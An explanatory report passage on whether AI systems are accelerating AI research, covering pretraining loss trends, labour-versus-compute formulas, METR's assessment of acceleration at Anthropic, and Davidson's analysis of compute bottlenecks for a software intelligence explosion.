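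Although loss began to fall faster, Techkoll reports that two indices that combine many capability tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no change in trend at that time. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, and that earlier progress came more from improvements in this skill. A sudden improvement in pretraining may therefore look like steady progress to users if it replaces another source of improvement that is slowing down.

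Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The published losses show that a lab can move quickly once its large runs work, but they are weak evidence that AI has begun to find major new architectures.

### Does compute for experiments limit AI-driven research?

If AI systems do most of the research, labs will have far more ideas than they can test at large scale. How much this limit on testing slows them matters for predictions of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware.

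Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, and a hundredfold increase makes it about 13 times as fast. Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, guessed in a 2024 interview that ten times the compute would make work on the Gemini models about five times as fast. That implies an exponent of about 0.7 for compute, compared with 0.45 in Greenblatt's formula.

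Tadepalli applied the formula to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had attributed about 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this compute reduces AI's share to less than half. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

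Greenblatt's formula sets no upper limit on what extra labour can achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether there might be one, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour appeared to replace compute readily. But when they accounted for the need for experiments to grow along with frontier models, they found that labour and compute were complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. The data covered only four companies, and the answer depends on whether a lab needs near-frontier tests before it can trust an idea, which is also the question that divides the two views of adoption.

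Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already made research about twice as fast without running short of compute. This counts against the view that compute is already a strict limit, though Davidson accepts that it could become one later. In the ladder example, agents can first remove the weeks of analysis. After that, only more compute or greater trust in small tests would save much time.

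Gains that grow with compute raise a separate problem, because a lab with a fixed amount of hardware would stop benefiting from their growth. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains the effect with a quantity called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In the models Davidson discusses, progress on fixed hardware speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If part of the measured growth in efficiency came from using the same algorithms with more compute, the estimate of r is too high.

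Davidson illustrates the size of the error with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would need 10^26 FLOPs to match the newer model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the company runs the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 FLOPs, the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, so the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson concludes that the correction is probably small, because companies likely compare algorithms every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

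The correction could still matter if r is close to the threshold between accelerating and slowing progress. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, and the logarithm of 2.5 is about 24 percent smaller than that of 3.3. This would reduce an estimated r of 1.2 to about 0.9, so progress would slow rather than accelerate. If all the improvements depended on scale as strongly as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the gain at fixed compute would be about 2.2 and r would fall by about 35 percent. Davidson asks companies to publish the comparison at fixed compute, which would replace these invented numbers with real ones.

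Forethought also gives an argument in the other direction. If each increase in compute makes a new set of algorithms worth using, past progress may be a poor guide to how many useful algorithms remain. An intelligence explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOPs could use algorithms that bring no benefit at 10^27 FLOPs.

Byrnes expects that a future kind of AI, not based on language models, could avoid much of the problem. It would need very little compute to learn from scratch, so researchers could test changes far more quickly than with language models. A lab would have little need to work up through smaller experiments, because it could run the full-size one at the start.
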